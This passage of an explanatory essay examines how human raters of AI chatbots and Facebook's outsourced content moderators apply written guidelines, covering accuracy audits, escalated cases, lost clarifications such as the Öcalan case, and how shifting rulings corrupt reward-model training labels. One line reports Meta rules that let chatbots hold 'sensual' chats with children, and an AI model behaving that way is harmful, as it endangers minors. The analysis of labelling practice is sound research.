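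Raters need no interpretation to count emojis or to spot a chatbot that claims to be a chef. The rule against claiming human experiences is harder to apply alongside the instruction to be warm. Suppose a user writes that the family dog died this morning and asks how to tell the children. ChatGPT begins, "I'm so sorry. I understand how hard this must be." One rater, Ana, marks the response down because she reads "I understand" as nearly the same as "I know what that's like", and a chatbot has never lost a pet. Another rater, Ben, thinks OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from inventing a life story. He sees "I understand" as an ordinary phrase like "I found", and thinks leaving it out would make the reply colder than the guide intends. Both readings fit the guide's examples, because the phrase falls between those it allows and those it forbids.

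Project Lily's contractors don't grade factual accuracy beyond obvious mistakes, according to Tom's Hardware, which infers that at least one other team checks accuracy separately. A contractor could therefore give a 7 to a well-written response containing an error that only a specialist would notice. What counts as obvious also varies by contractor, since a pharmacist will spot a wrong dose that a teacher won't. The omission may do little damage if OpenAI combines these scores with separate accuracy checks, but otherwise the ratings will favor confident prose whether or not it is true.

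Contractors should escalate tasks that raise potential safety concerns or contain personal information. The project is separate from OpenAI's reviews of users who may be planning to hurt someone. As with accuracy, OpenAI has divided the work so that Lily contractors can concentrate on how responses are written. Narrower tasks are easier to define, but someone else then has to decide how much weight to give each team's scores.

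OpenAI recruits some of the contractors through Crossing Hurdles. Mercor, the company behind the sample instructions, handles their pay, which one contractor put at more than $50 an hour. The intent behind a rule could get lost at each firm between OpenAI and its raters, although the reporting doesn't establish which of them writes or revises the guides.

That contractor also told 404 Media that the guidelines change often and have contradicted one another, according to IBTimes Australia. Revision alone isn't a sign of bad management, since Ouyang and colleagues also changed their instructions as they learned what they wanted to measure, and fixed ones that proved confusing or inconsistent. Still, changes can affect the training data if the developer combines labels collected before and after them.

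For example, suppose contractors complete 1,000 comparisons under an old guide that doesn't mention emojis, and prefer the emoji-free response 40% of the time. A new guide discourages emojis, and contractors choose the emoji-free response in 90% of the next 3,000 comparisons. Across all 4,000 comparisons, they choose it 3,100 times, or 77.5% of the time. Under the formula that relates choices to scores, the score gap between the two kinds of response is ln(0.775/0.225), or about 1.2. The new labels alone would give about 2.2. The model would therefore learn a weaker preference against emojis than OpenAI currently wants. A developer can prevent this by recording which version of the guide each contractor used and discarding the old labels.

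Contradictions are more serious than revisions because careful records don't resolve them. A rater who finds two incompatible instructions has to choose one. But this complaint comes from one person, who described the problem only in general terms, so the contradictions might have concerned something central, such as how warm ChatGPT should be, or a detail of formatting.

*People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), a later report, describes another internal document, written for contractors who check other contractors' work. These reviewers may not use AI, even for translation, and they look for raters who do. Some raters have lost their jobs for using it. According to another document, some OpenAI projects have more than ten thousand contractors. With that many people, a question about the phrase "I understand" could get different answers in different chat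 channels.

### What leaked documents can establish

In *Meta's AI rules have let bots hold 'sensual' chats with kids*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) calls documents like Meta's some of the best documentation of how chatbots can be expected to behave. He has a point, since they are often more concrete than a public policy. They are good evidence of what a company told its staff or raters, especially when the company confirms they are authentic, as Meta did.

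Published and leaked instructions are weaker evidence of what raters did than of what they were told. One contractor who had worked on models for several companies told Cox that they sometimes chose responses at random or deliberately picked the worst one. That is an extreme case, but ordinary raters may also skim the guide, forget an update or follow a colleague's shortcut.

A document can also be hard to connect to a model. According to The Insider's Russian summary, *OpenAI платит людям-подрядчикам за чтение личных переписок пользователей с ChatGPT*, the Lily material doesn't identify the model that the ratings train. Surge works for several developers, and its guidance might have applied to one, all or none of them. Asking a chatbot Surge's pairs of questions would not show whether the guidance was used to train it. A matching answer could come from another company's similar rules, and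 a mismatch could mean that later training replaced the effect of the labels.

Surge disputes that its guidance mattered, telling Inc. that the document was "several years old" and purely for internal research. Inc. found that it was last updated in July 2024, a year before the report. Both could be accurate if Surge wrote the document earlier and kept editing it. The introduction addresses people marking responses as safe or unsafe, which suggests that raters used the document, but they may have done so for internal research.

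The other texts also show instructions at only one point in time. Raters used the InstructGPT instructions to evaluate a model that OpenAI has long since replaced, Meta has removed passages that Reuters quoted, and Lily's guides were apparently still changing when Cox saw them. Changes to Google's manual are easier to track because each edition is dated.

Journalists also choose what to quote, and they naturally choose the strangest lines. A few disturbing passages from a 200-page document show that Meta approved them, but not how many of the other pages are clear or how often contractors ran into the unclear ones. Finding that out would require comparing the instructions with the labels people produced under them. OpenAI made a limited comparison possible for InstructGPT by publishing its instructions along with figures on how often its contractors agreed with one another. None of the leaks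 include such figures.

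## How social media platforms enforce their written rules

Social media companies have paid people to apply vague written rules since the 2000s, and outsiders know far more about this work than about AI rating. Journalists have obtained training slides and interviewed moderators, and Facebook (now Meta) let outside experts examine parts of its system. Moderators and AI raters do similar work, since both quickly apply guidelines that someone else wrote.

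### From personal judgment to yes-or-no questions

According to Vice's 2018 investigation *The Impossible Job*, Facebook's early moderators once had a single page of instructions, which told them to take down anything that made them uncomfortable. In 2009, MySpace banned Holocaust denial and gave its moderators wide latitude to delete it under a rule against content meant to make a group of people "feel bad".

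Facebook tested letting moderators use their own judgment and gave it up. Dave Willner, its first head of content policy, told Vice that when the company compared two moderators' answers, the answers often differed. "If you can't ensure consistency, Facebook functionally has no policy," he said. Vice reports no figures from the test, and none on how consistently MySpace's moderators applied their rule, so it's unclear how much Facebook gained by switching. But Willner's argument is hard to reject for a company that wants to treat a post the same way in Dublin and in California.

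Facebook broke its rules into yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions whose answers determined whether a post was removed. Monika Bickert, who ran the policy team, explained that the company told moderators to remove whatever met its criteria instead of asking whether they found it hateful. In *Hard Questions* (2018), Facebook said that ideally two people reviewing the same posts would always make the same decisions, but conceded that judgments vary when a policy isn't prescriptive enough.

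Facebook's published rules, called the Community Standards, didn't contain all of the criteria its moderators used. The exact criteria were in longer internal guidelines and training slides, and users were unlikely to guess some of them. Facebook publicly banned white supremacy, but under training slides that Vice obtained, moderators had to allow white nationalism, including calls for an exclusively white state, unless the post explicitly excluded other protected groups. A spokesperson said this was because Facebook had to apply the same rule to Black separatists, Zionists and the Basque movement.

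Facebook changed this rule in March 2019 during a civil rights audit led by Laura Murphy, a civil liberties advocate, with the lawyer Megan Cacace. In *Facebook's Civil Rights Audit*, Murphy and Cacace (2019) welcomed the change but found that the new ban covered only posts that used the terms "white nationalism" or "white separatism". Posts that promoted the same ideas in other words stayed up, and Facebook still hadn't widened the ban when the audit ended in 2020.

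The auditors, Murphy and Cacace, explain that moderators had no authority to depart from the policy's wording, even for a post that seemed to fall within its spirit, though they could flag it for someone more senior. Moderators therefore couldn't follow Fuller's advice to read a rule in light of its purpose. The auditors accepted that this restriction promoted consistency and guarded against bias, but thought it also produced blunter rules.

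### Thirty seconds per post

For *The Trauma Floor* (2019), Casey Newton interviewed a dozen current and former employees of Cognizant, a firm that moderated posts for Facebook in Phoenix, Arizona. A moderator he calls Miguel reviewed up to 400 posts a day and spent less than 30 seconds on each. Miguel decided whether each post broke Facebook's rules and, if so, selected the rule it broke. Removing a post correctly but choosing the wrong reason counted as an error.

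The reasons for deleting a post often overlap. A moderator told Vice that he and his colleagues could argue for days over which reason to give for deleting a post that insulted Ivanka Trump and used an antisemitic slur for her husband, although the slur alone was enough to remove it.

Miguel found some of the rules baffling. He left up "Autistic people should be sterilized" because autism wasn't a protected characteristic, Facebook's term for traits such as race and sex that its hate speech rules cover. He would have removed the same sentence about men. Yet Murphy and Cacace's report, published four months later, lists "serious disease or disability" among the protected characteristics. Facebook may have changed the rule in the meantime, or the Phoenix moderators may not have counted autism as a serious disability. In the second case, the decision depended on an undefined word, which Facebook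 had built its system to avoid.

Moderators also had several places to look for the current rule. Newton lists the guidelines, a 15,000-word supplement on difficult questions, moderators' discussions among themselves, and near-daily posts on Workplace, Facebook's internal social network. Workplace sorted posts by engagement, so old guidance could appear above new. After events such as the 2017 Las Vegas shooting, managers would tell moderators to remove a video and a few hours later tell them to leave it up. Moderators followed whichever post they saw, which led to mistakes that better wording wouldn't have prevented, since each instruction was clear.

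Cognizant sometimes made its own rules for cases the guidelines didn't cover. Its managers discouraged moderators from sending questions to Facebook, apparently because they feared annoying the client. Three former moderators told Newton that the standards didn't explicitly prohibit erotic asphyxiation, so a team leader ruled that images of choking could stay up unless the fingers pressed into the skin. Moderators could apply that ruling in a second or two, and Facebook might never have learned of it.

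### The accuracy score

Facebook told its contractors to put accuracy above every other measure. Each week it randomly selected 50 or 60 of the roughly 1,500 decisions made by Miguel, a moderator at the contractor Cognizant. A quality reviewer at Cognizant judged those posts again, and Facebook's own staff rechecked some of the reviewer's decisions. Miguel's accuracy score reflected how often they agreed with him.

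Facebook's target was 95%, though one of Vice's sources had put it at 98% a few months earlier, perhaps for a different site. The Phoenix site never met the 95% target for long. Its score was usually in the high 80s or low 90s, and was about 92% when Newton was writing. At 92%, the auditors would disagree with about 120 of the 1,500 decisions a moderator makes in a week, including those where only the reason was wrong.

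Because the samples were small, chance had a large effect on individual scores. A moderator who would agree with the auditors on 95% of all posts would have three or more disagreements in a sample of 50, and so score 94% or lower, in about 46% of weeks. A moderator who would agree with them on 97% would still miss the target in about 19% of weeks. Averaging scores over several weeks would help, but Newton doesn't mention whether Cognizant did so.

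Cognizant moderators whose accuracy scores fell below 95 risked losing their jobs, so they had good reason to appeal every error. They called a successful appeal "getting the point back". Cognizant later made appeals harder by requiring a more senior moderator to approve them first. Some moderators appealed to Facebook, which did not always reply before Cognizant fired them. Others pressured the quality reviewers. One former reviewer, Randy, said that moderators tried to intimidate him into changing a ruling five or six times in a year, sometimes by waiting at his car. He said he began bringing a gun to work.

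A Facebook spokeswoman told Newton that such stories didn't reflect the daily experience of most of its contractors. A dozen interviews at a site with about 1,000 moderators can't show how common the threats were. Newton's account of the scoring is better supported, because Facebook had described auditing a sample of decisions every week and auditing the auditors too.

The score also affected how moderators interpreted the rules. Trainers told them to consider each post as a whole, but one moderator told Vice that the scoring pushed everyone to rely on the most clearly defined rules. If a post was hateful in context but met none of the listed criteria, it was safer to leave it up, since an auditor would probably do the same. Hart criticized judges for taking this shortcut, and Facebook's moderators had a financial reason to take it.

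Guy Rosen, a Facebook vice president, told Vice that adding an exception to a rule could make it fit unusual cases better but might also lower accuracy. A company that judges its moderation by how often reviewers agree therefore has a reason to prefer crude rules.

### Agreement with the company

Miguel thought the score was fake. He told Newton that if he and the auditor both allowed an obvious sale of heroin, Cognizant would count the decision as correct because they had agreed.

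Agreement can still be the right thing to measure. Facebook wrote the rules and is entitled to say what they mean, so its moderators are in the role Coyne calls extension, and their decisions should be scored against those of the people who wrote the rules. But another Cognizant employee, who earned a dollar an hour more than Miguel, checked his work first. If the whole site had adopted the rule about fingers and skin, its quality reviewers would have marked decisions that followed it correct, and Facebook would have found the mistake only if its staff happened to recheck one.

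An average also doesn't show how moderators handle borderline cases. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 posts are clear and 100 are ambiguous. If moderators match the auditors on 98% of the clear posts and half of the ambiguous ones, their overall score is 93.2%, slightly better than Phoenix's, even though they do no better than chance on the ambiguous posts.

A low score is also hard to interpret, because a moderator loses the same point whether she followed an old Workplace post, read an unclear rule differently from the auditor, or refused to apply a rule she thinks is wrong.

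### Questions before the decision

In Facebook's standard tool, moderators chose whether to remove a post and then answered questions about the reason. That order may encourage them to look for a rule that supports a choice they have already made.

People often complained to the auditors that Facebook removed posts condemning racism. An investigation found that the tool moderators used sometimes failed to show a photo's caption right beside it. A moderator might delete a photo of a racist poster without noticing that the user had written "This was on my street this morning. Disgusting." Facebook agreed to make the context more visible and to add a prompt for moderators to check whether the user was condemning the hate speech.

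Facebook also tested the reverse order, which it called information-first review. Moderators answered a series of questions about the post, and the answers led to the decision. It promised Murphy and Cacace that it would adopt the new order if the pilot substantially improved accuracy, and would otherwise look for another method.

Murphy and Cacace (2020), in the final report of *Facebook's Civil Rights Audit*, called the pilot of information-first review successful. They relay Facebook's statement that moderators found the new approach more intuitive and easier to apply, but they give no accuracy figures for it. They also report that in another pilot, moderators who handled only a few types of violation for six months made more accurate decisions, with fewer wrongful removals. New America's *A Deeper Look at Facebook's Second Update of their Civil Rights Audit* (2019), a think tank's response,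 had urged Facebook to publish the results of such tests. Facebook nonetheless planned to use information-first review for all posts flagged as hate speech in North America and then to expand it.

The method seems most useful when the questions are easier than the decision. Moderators can usually tell whether a caption criticizes a poster, but it is harder to tell whether a post is funny. The auditors had objected to an exception for humor in the hate speech rules because moderators would disagree about what counted as a joke. Facebook replaced it with a narrower exception for satire, which it defined as using irony, exaggeration, mockery or absurdity "with the intent to expose or critique" people, behaviors or opinions. Moderators still have to infer the user's intent, but they now have a definition of what to look for.

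### What the advisory group concluded

Outsiders could see few of Facebook's accuracy figures. *Assessing YouTube, Facebook and Twitter's Content Takedown Policies* (2019) describes YouTube's April 2018 release of data on its removals as a first for any internet platform. Facebook's enforcement reports also counted removals, but removal counts don't show how many removals were correct.

Facebook asked the Data Transparency Advisory Group, a panel of academics chaired by Tracey Meares and Tom Tyler of Yale, to assess its published figures. The members were not Facebook employees but were paid, which Princeton SPIA (2019), the university's school of public affairs, called standard for such boards. In May 2019 the group concluded that Facebook's mix of automated and human review suited the volume of posts, and that its metrics were reasonable and resembled the way governments measure crime.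 Radha Iyengar Plumb, then Facebook's head of product policy research, wrote in *An Independent Report on How We Measure Content Moderation* that the group also found the accuracy audits well designed "if executed as described".

That condition matters because the group examined the design and not how it worked in practice. *Exploring feedback from data and governance experts* (Plumb, 2019) explained that the members had no access to user data and didn't audit the data underlying the metrics, so they could not have noticed a quality reviewer giving a point back out of fear for their safety on the way home.

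The group also made 15 recommendations. It wanted Facebook to publish its accuracy rates and, separately, how often it reversed decisions on appeal, and to compare moderators' decisions with users' interpretations of the rules as well as the company's own "correct" interpretation. Facebook agreed to implement five, was still working out how to carry out six, and looked for alternatives to the other four.

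Asked for accuracy rates, Plumb pointed to "ambiguous" content, where reasonable people might disagree about whether a post breaks the rules. If they disagree, it's hard to say whether a label is accurate. Facebook was refining its policies to reduce the ambiguity but expected some to remain. This position is reasonable, but it is hard to reconcile with how moderators were treated. The random samples of their work presumably included ambiguous posts, and Cognizant could fire people partly for errors that Facebook's own research staff found hard to define.

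Facebook declined to check moderators' decisions against users' interpretations of its rules. Plumb argued that users often don't know or understand the rules, and that few of their reports lead to action. That is a good reason not to grade moderators by what users think, but a weaker reason not to study how much moderators and users disagree. Facebook did say it would explore more systematic research on users' interpretations.

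### Precision and the changes since 2025

Meta's *Precision* (2025) defines precision, a measure of enforcement accuracy, as the share of posts Meta acted against that actually broke its rules. To estimate this, people label a sample of those posts again. Two people may review the same post, and if they disagree, a third breaks the tie. Meta reports the result as a range to allow for sampling error. Precision of 98% to 99%, for example, would mean that 9,800 to 9,900 of every 10,000 actions were correct.

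When the first two reviewers disagree, a third decides whether the post breaks the rules, but the post remains ambiguous. Suppose each reviewer has a 60% chance of deciding that a particular post is a violation. The first two will disagree 48% of the time, and after the tiebreak the post will count as a violation about 65% of the time. Meta will then record its removal as either correct or incorrect. The published range doesn't reflect this uncertainty, because it accounts only for chance in which posts were sampled. Publishing how often a third reviewer was needed would show how often reviewers interpret the policy differently.

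Precision also doesn't count harmful posts that Meta leaves up, so Miguel's heroin advertisement would not affect it. A company can therefore raise its precision by removing fewer doubtful posts. Suppose it makes 800 removals in clear cases, 99% of them correct, and 200 in doubtful cases, 50% of them correct. Its precision is 89.2%. If it stops removing doubtful posts, its precision rises to 99%, but its moderators interpret the rules no better than before, and 100 posts that broke the rules now stay up.

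In January 2025, Meta ended its fact-checking program in the United States, loosened its rules on subjects such as immigration and gender, and announced that its automated systems would focus on illegal content and severe violations. For less serious violations, it would wait for a user to report the post. Meta justified the change partly by estimating that one or two of every ten removals in December 2024 might have been mistakes.

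Changing the rules also changes which decisions are accurate. In 2018 Vice obtained a training slide with an image that described transgender and other identities as mental disorders. Facebook's training material from May 2018 allowed the image because it didn't depict a person. Within months, the company told moderators to remove it as a statement of inferiority. The company's January 2025 rules allow users to allege mental illness on the basis of gender or sexual orientation, so the image would probably be acceptable again.

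People make fewer of the decisions than they used to. Murphy and Cacace reported in 2020 that of the hate speech Facebook removed, software had found 89% before any user reported it, up from 24% in December 2017. In 2020, Facebook removed posts automatically only if they closely matched earlier violations or common attacks. Moderators decided the rest because they could judge context. Meta shifted more of the review itself to automated systems in 2025 and 2026. People still label the samples that Meta uses to decide whether a removal was correct.

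### From one post to every answer

A moderator who wrongly removes a post affects one user, who can appeal and perhaps get the post back, whereas an interpretation shared by many raters can affect all of a chatbot's later answers. But moderators' mistakes can now spread too. Vice reported that Facebook was already training many of its detection tools on its moderators' decisions, so the software could have learned to repeat a mistake that moderators often made in 2018.

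When labels are used as training data, the kind of error matters more than the number of errors. Suppose two teams of raters, led by Ana and Ben, each judge 1,000 pairs of responses. In 20 of the pairs, the better choice depends on whether a moral sentence makes a refusal judgmental, and the policy writers think it does. Ben's team gets all 20 wrong but makes no other mistakes, so it scores 98%. Ana's team interprets the rule as the policy writers do but makes 50 careless errors spread evenly across the pairs, including one of the 20, so it scores 95%.

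Ana's careless errors mostly weaken the signal without reversing it, so a reward model trained on her team's labels would still learn to score refusals lower for moral sentences. A model trained on labels from Ben's team would learn to score refusals with such sentences higher. A developer that judged the two teams the way Facebook judged its moderators would keep Ben's team.

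## Escalated cases and accumulated clarifications

Ben's team could have avoided its 20 wrong labels by asking one question about moral sentences and getting the right answer. Escalation means sending a case to someone with the authority to decide it when the rules don't settle it. The answer, called a clarification, then becomes part of the working rules. Facebook's outsourced moderation is the best-documented example, because reporters interviewed people at several levels and obtained many of the clarifications.

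### From the moderator to the policy team

When a post puzzled Miguel, the Phoenix moderator, he could raise his hand, and a "subject matter expert", a fellow contractor who knew the rules better, would walk over and advise him. Cognizant also had a policy team that interpreted Facebook's rules for its moderators. BuzzFeed News' *Burt's Bush And XXXTentacion's Death* (2019), which draws on interviews with moderators and hundreds of leaked pages, reports that the team had six or seven people. Moderators in Phoenix said that one middle manager did most of the interpreting there.

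Moderators couldn't contact Facebook themselves, so their team leaders entered unresolved questions in a spreadsheet for Facebook's staff. According to Vice, the hardest cases went to an internal group called Risk and Response, which decided them by email or in a quick meeting. If no written rule applied, the group could make a "spirit of the policy" decision in line with earlier ones. Sheryl Sandberg, then Facebook's chief operating officer, set up a weekly meeting on escalated cases, where team leads chose which to raise with Mark Zuckerberg. The policy team then tried to turn individual decisions into general rules.

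Only Facebook could change the rules, but moderators had to act on posts while they waited, so the contractor's staff often decided first. After the rapper XXXTentacion was murdered in June 2018, users posted jokes about his death, and some condemned him over his arrest for domestic battery. Moderators would normally mark mockery of a death as cruel, which blurs the post. Cognizant's team leaders told them to keep doing so, and moderators ended up deleting posts that merely condemned domestic abusers. When the leaders eventually reported the trend, Facebook reversed their decision and allowed the mockery because he was a "violent criminal". Its written exemption covered people convicted of violent crimes, but he had died awaiting trial.

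Some cases go straight to senior staff because a journalist, a government or a politician asks about a post. When the actor Burt Reynolds died in 2018, fans posted his nude 1972 magazine photo. Moderators removed it because it showed pubic hair and because he covered his genitals with his arm, when the rules allowed only objects. Reporters noticed, and by the next day Facebook told them that automatic nudity detection had removed the photos by mistake and that it would restore them. Its contractors learned about the exception four days later, and BuzzFeed News reports that they had kept deleting the photo until then.

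### Questions that never reach the top

Asking questions takes up a moderator's time. Miguel had no formal quota, but managers asked him to explain himself when his daily count of posts fell from around 400 into the 200s. If he handled about one post a minute and each question took five minutes, he could ask 20 questions a day before his count dropped to 300. Time alone would therefore not stop a careful moderator from asking about the hardest posts. Taking a question to Facebook was harder, because Cognizant's managers discouraged it.

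Facebook often left questions in the spreadsheet unanswered. Sometimes its answer reached only one moderator, so others asked the same question again. Over Christmas 2018 its replies slowed so much that many moderators assumed the staff had gone on holiday.

Other questions aren't escalated because nobody notices them. Facebook had a separate rule for mocking a "premature" death but didn't define the word. When Senator John McCain died of a brain tumor at 81, some moderators debated whether he had outlived the average American man, and one moderator thought others treated every death as premature. Moderators said Cognizant's managers asked Facebook what the word meant only after his televised funeral.

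Tarleton Gillespie, a Microsoft researcher who wrote a book on content moderation, told BuzzFeed News that faster communication would solve only part of this. He said Facebook acts as if its policies are clear at the top and only need to be passed down, but they aren't clear there either. Hart would have expected this, since whoever wrote "premature" may never have thought about an 81-year-old with cancer.

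### Known Questions and the list of changes

Facebook collected the answers in Known Questions, a supplement on difficult questions. Moderators had to consult it every day as a separate document until 2018, when Facebook merged it into its longer internal guidelines to make it easier to search. Newton compares it to the Talmud, the body of rabbinic commentary on Jewish law.

Some entries in Known Questions drew very fine distinctions. Vice News found two example comments that both described voting as a COVID risk. Moderators were to leave up "Don't risk contracting COVID, avoid the polling station today" but remove "If you want to guarantee catching COVID, go vote today!" The reason may be that the removed comment falsely claims that voting guarantees infection, while the other only gives advice. A moderator who guessed that reason could apply it to a third comment, but one who didn't might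 decide that the exclamation mark or the sarcasm mattered.

A clarification also creates new borderline cases. Some months after McCain's death, Facebook defined a premature death as one caused by "external forces", such as an accident, a murder or a suicide. That settled his case, but under the same definition a nine-year-old who dies of leukemia has not died prematurely. In January 2019, Facebook told moderators to take recent heartbreak into account when a post expressed hatred of a gender. This allowed "I just broke up with my boyfriend, and I hate all men", although "I hate all men" alone still broke the rules. Moderators would then have to decide whether to make the same exception for a woman whose male boss had just fired her.

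Vice obtained a training presentation on hate speech whose list of additions, removals and clarifications showed more than 20 revisions in five months, or nearly one a week. BuzzFeed News reviewed 18 of the slide decks that announced updates in 2018 and 2019. One from December 2018 covered the vomiting emoji, dead suicide bombers, cannibalism and the difference between high-risk and low-risk viral challenges. Another included a change about animal sales in a longer update on eating disorders and self-harm.

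Facebook (2021) described a more orderly process to its Oversight Board, a body it created to hear appeals against its decisions. It said that specialists write detailed guidelines into the tool moderators use, and that trainers explain minor changes by video and larger ones in class over the two weeks before the change takes effect. This could work well for planned changes, but it is too slow for a celebrity's death or a photo in the news, which moderators have to deal with the same day.

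In June 2019, a photo of a Salvadoran father and daughter who had drowned trying to enter the United States spread within an hour. Moderators were supposed to blur images of "violent death", and one of them argued that these deaths weren't violent because nobody had drowned the pair. More than 24 hours later, Cognizant's leaders ruled that the deaths were violent. The next morning they also withdrew an exception for a famous 2015 photo of a drowned Syrian boy. The two rulings were consistent, but moderators had to revise an old decision because of a new one.

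AI rating projects build up rules in the same way, though outsiders have seen less of them. The InstructGPT team's chat room and Project Lily's changing guides are examples. A chat is faster than a spreadsheet because the rater may get an answer directly from a researcher. But raters who don't read the chat miss the answer, and one who joins a month later may never scroll back that far. Raters can also mistake a colleague's confident guess for a ruling. Similarly, most of Cognizant's moderators couldn't tell whether a clarification came from Facebook or from their own managers.

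### Guidance missing from the public rules

The Oversight Board's 2021 decision *Öcalan's isolation* concerns a case in which Facebook had lost one of its own clarifications. An Instagram user in the United States posted a picture of Abdullah Öcalan and invited people to discuss his solitary confinement in Turkey. Öcalan is a founder of the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK), an armed group that Facebook lists as dangerous. Facebook's public rules banned "support" for dangerous people but didn't define the word. A moderator removed the post as a call to support Öcalan and the PKK, and a second moderator agreed.

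Partly because of concern about Öcalan's imprisonment, Facebook wrote internal guidance in 2017 that let users discuss the conditions in which dangerous people were confined. It failed to transfer the guidance to a new review system in 2018. The text remained in a training annex but was hard to find, and the policy team hadn't shared it among its own members. Facebook rediscovered the guidance only while preparing its explanation for the Board, and then restored the post.

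Two moderators had therefore consistently applied the rules they had. A quality reviewer without the guidance would probably have marked both decisions correct. The user couldn't have cited the exception either, because it had never appeared in the public rules. The Board concluded that keeping exceptions secret had allowed the mistake to go unnoticed for about three years. It also thought the post didn't amount to "support" even without the guidance, so the moderators could have reached the right decision by reading the public rules carefully.

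The Oversight Board has found other gaps between the public and internal rules. Meta's internal guidance counted a "serious physical injury" as a "medical condition" under its bullying rules, and the Board told the company to explain this to users. In another case, Known Questions defined praise of a dangerous organization to include content that "seeks to make others think more positively" about it, which could cover an accurate news report of something good the organization had done. The Board asked Meta to delete the example and to make clear to moderators that news reporting may include positive statements.

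After the Guardian published leaked moderation documents in 2017, Monika Bickert said that Facebook kept some methods private to discourage "workarounds" (Fortune, 2017). This is a serious concern for a list of banned drug slang, which dealers would read closely. It is a much weaker reason to withhold an exception that lets people discuss a prisoner's treatment, since someone who uses that exception is doing what Facebook wants to allow.

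Meta has responded by publishing more of its definitions while keeping control of the rest. The Oversight Board (2023) lists its early recommendations with Meta's answers. In a case about a Nazi quote, the Board had asked Meta to publicly explain "praise", "support" and "representation" in a way that matched its internal definitions. In a case about a protest in India, it had asked Meta to publish its enforcement criteria and align them with the internal ones. Meta agreed to both in part, and by January 2023 the Board had found published evidence that Meta had carried out its commitments. Meta declined to publish its list of dangerous people and organizations.

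In the Öcalan case, Facebook promised to restore the missing guidance, train moderators on it within two weeks, and state publicly that users may discuss human rights abuses related to dangerous people. It also agreed to check whether it had lost any other guidance, but did not commit to publishing its findings, although the Board had asked it to.

The Oversight Board was still raising similar problems in 2026. In a ruling on videos of sexual harassment on public transportation in India and Brazil, it asked Meta to give reviewers clearer guidance on posts meant to raise awareness (*Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions*).

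### Rulings compared with precedent

A legal precedent is on record, public, usually reasoned and binding on lower courts. Facebook's clarifications had these four features to different degrees.

Facebook recorded many of its rulings, but in several places, and it lost at least one for three years. Managers gave others only verbally, while walking around the office. Most rulings were not public.

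Judging by the leaked examples, Facebook rarely gave reasons for its rulings, though even a bad reason is useful. Facebook said it allowed jokes about XXXTentacion because he was a violent criminal. Moderators could see that this reason conflicted with the requirement of a conviction. Without the reason, they could not have noticed the conflict or worked out whom else the ruling covered.

Moderators had to follow the rulings because their accuracy scores and jobs depended on it, but Facebook could reverse a ruling in its next update without explaining what was wrong with the earlier answer. A high court can also overrule itself, but it normally has to say so, and the losing side's lawyers will point out any earlier case it has ignored.

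The Oversight Board comes closer to a court. It publishes its reasons, and Meta must follow its decision on the post in question. But it influences the wording of the rules mostly through recommendations, which aren't binding. According to Meta's *Oversight Board recommendations*, the company has committed only to consider them and to reply publicly within 60 days.

In *Case Law Grounding* (2023), Quan Ze Chen and Amy Zhang of the University of Washington compared decisions based on a group's rulings in earlier cases with decisions based on written guidelines. On two tasks, both people and language models came closer to the group's own judgments when they used the earlier cases, though the size of the gain varied between tasks and groups.

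That result supports giving Ana and Ben a file of past decisions about refusals. It is weaker evidence for doing the same in a large rating project, where someone has to keep the file consistent as several people add to it over many months.

*Case Repositories* (2023), by Kevin Feng, Chen and colleagues, proposes building such a file deliberately. The paper suggests collecting questions that people might ask an AI system in one field, having experts identify the features that matter, using a language model to generate variations, and asking members of the public to judge them. Varying the cases could reveal gaps in a policy before raters encounter them. In the McCain case, changing only the age and the cause of death would have shown that "premature" needed a definition.

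### Three rulings on "judgmental"

Suppose a developer's researchers answer raters' questions about judgmental refusals in a shared thread. In week 1, a rater asks about a refusal that consists only of "I can't help with that." The researcher on duty thinks users will assume the chatbot despises them, so rules that unexplained refusals are judgmental.

In week 3, another rater asks about "I can't help, because you're planning to hurt someone." A different researcher rules that an explanation is judgmental if it refers to the user's plans, because that amounts to an accusation. In week 5, Ben finally asks about "Hurting people is wrong." A manager rules that an explanation in general terms is also judgmental, because users feel lectured.

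Each ruling responds to a reasonable complaint, and a refusal can satisfy any two of them. "Hurting people is wrong" explains the refusal without referring to the user's plans, "You're planning to hurt someone" explains it without a general lecture, and the bare refusal neither accuses nor lectures. But an explanation must either refer to the user's plans or be general, so no refusal can satisfy all three. Under the OpenAI rubric, every refusal of this request now loses a point.

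Each researcher in the thread answered the question in front of them, and nobody was careless, but no one had the job of checking new answers against old ones. If the researchers had recorded their reasons, the manager might have noticed the problem, because the worry about contempt in week 1 is a reason to allow some kind of explanation. The manager could then have asked for an explanation that refers to company rules and amended the week 3 and week 5 rulings to allow it.

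### Labels from before and after a ruling

Raters on this project also compare the bare refusal with the one that includes "Hurting people is wrong." Before Ben's question, the rulings favor the version with the moral sentence because it gives an explanation. Suppose raters choose that version in 80% of 2,000 comparisons. After the manager's ruling, both versions break a rule. Most raters follow the newest rule they remember, so raters choose the version with the moral sentence in only 30% of the next 2,000 comparisons.

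In the combined dataset, raters chose the moral sentence in 2,200 of 4,000 comparisons, or 55%. A reward model fitted to these comparisons would score it about 0.2 higher than the bare refusal, although the manager had just ruled against it. A researcher might also mistake the split for a disagreement in values about moralizing chatbots and start a long discussion about whose values should prevail, when it was mainly caused by when the comparisons were made.

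Recording the guideline version with each label would reveal this. Discarding the old labels would fix the emoji comparisons, but it wouldn't be enough here. Raters made the newest labels under contradictory instructions, so those labels partly reflect which ruling each rater remembered. The researchers would have to settle the contradiction and then have people label the affected comparisons again. At two minutes each, 4,000 comparisons would take one person about 133 hours, or a little over three weeks of work.

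The same problem came up with real data in the Öcalan case. The Oversight Board recommended that Facebook check its automated systems and, where necessary, exclude training data from mistakes that moderators had made because the guidance was missing. Facebook declined, explaining that moderators answer a series of guiding questions about each post and that their answers help train its software to predict violations. The lost guidance was part of the additional material that helps moderators interpret those questions, so Facebook said that no training data came directly from it and that its absence hadn't affected the automated systems.

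That argument is hard to accept without evidence. Facebook itself said that the additional material makes moderators' decisions more accurate and leaves less room for interpretation. If a moderator wrongly decides that a post supports a terrorist because she lacks that material, she will probably answer the guiding questions wrongly too, and Facebook trains its software on those answers. The overall effect on the software may have been tiny, since posts about Öcalan's confinement are a very small share of what moderators review, but wrong labels could have been common among posts about the treatment of imprisoned militants. Facebook had also told the Board that it couldn't determine how many posts moderators had removed while the guidance was missing, so it would probably have struggled to find the affected labels even if it had agreed to exclude them.

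## What workers report about subcontracting

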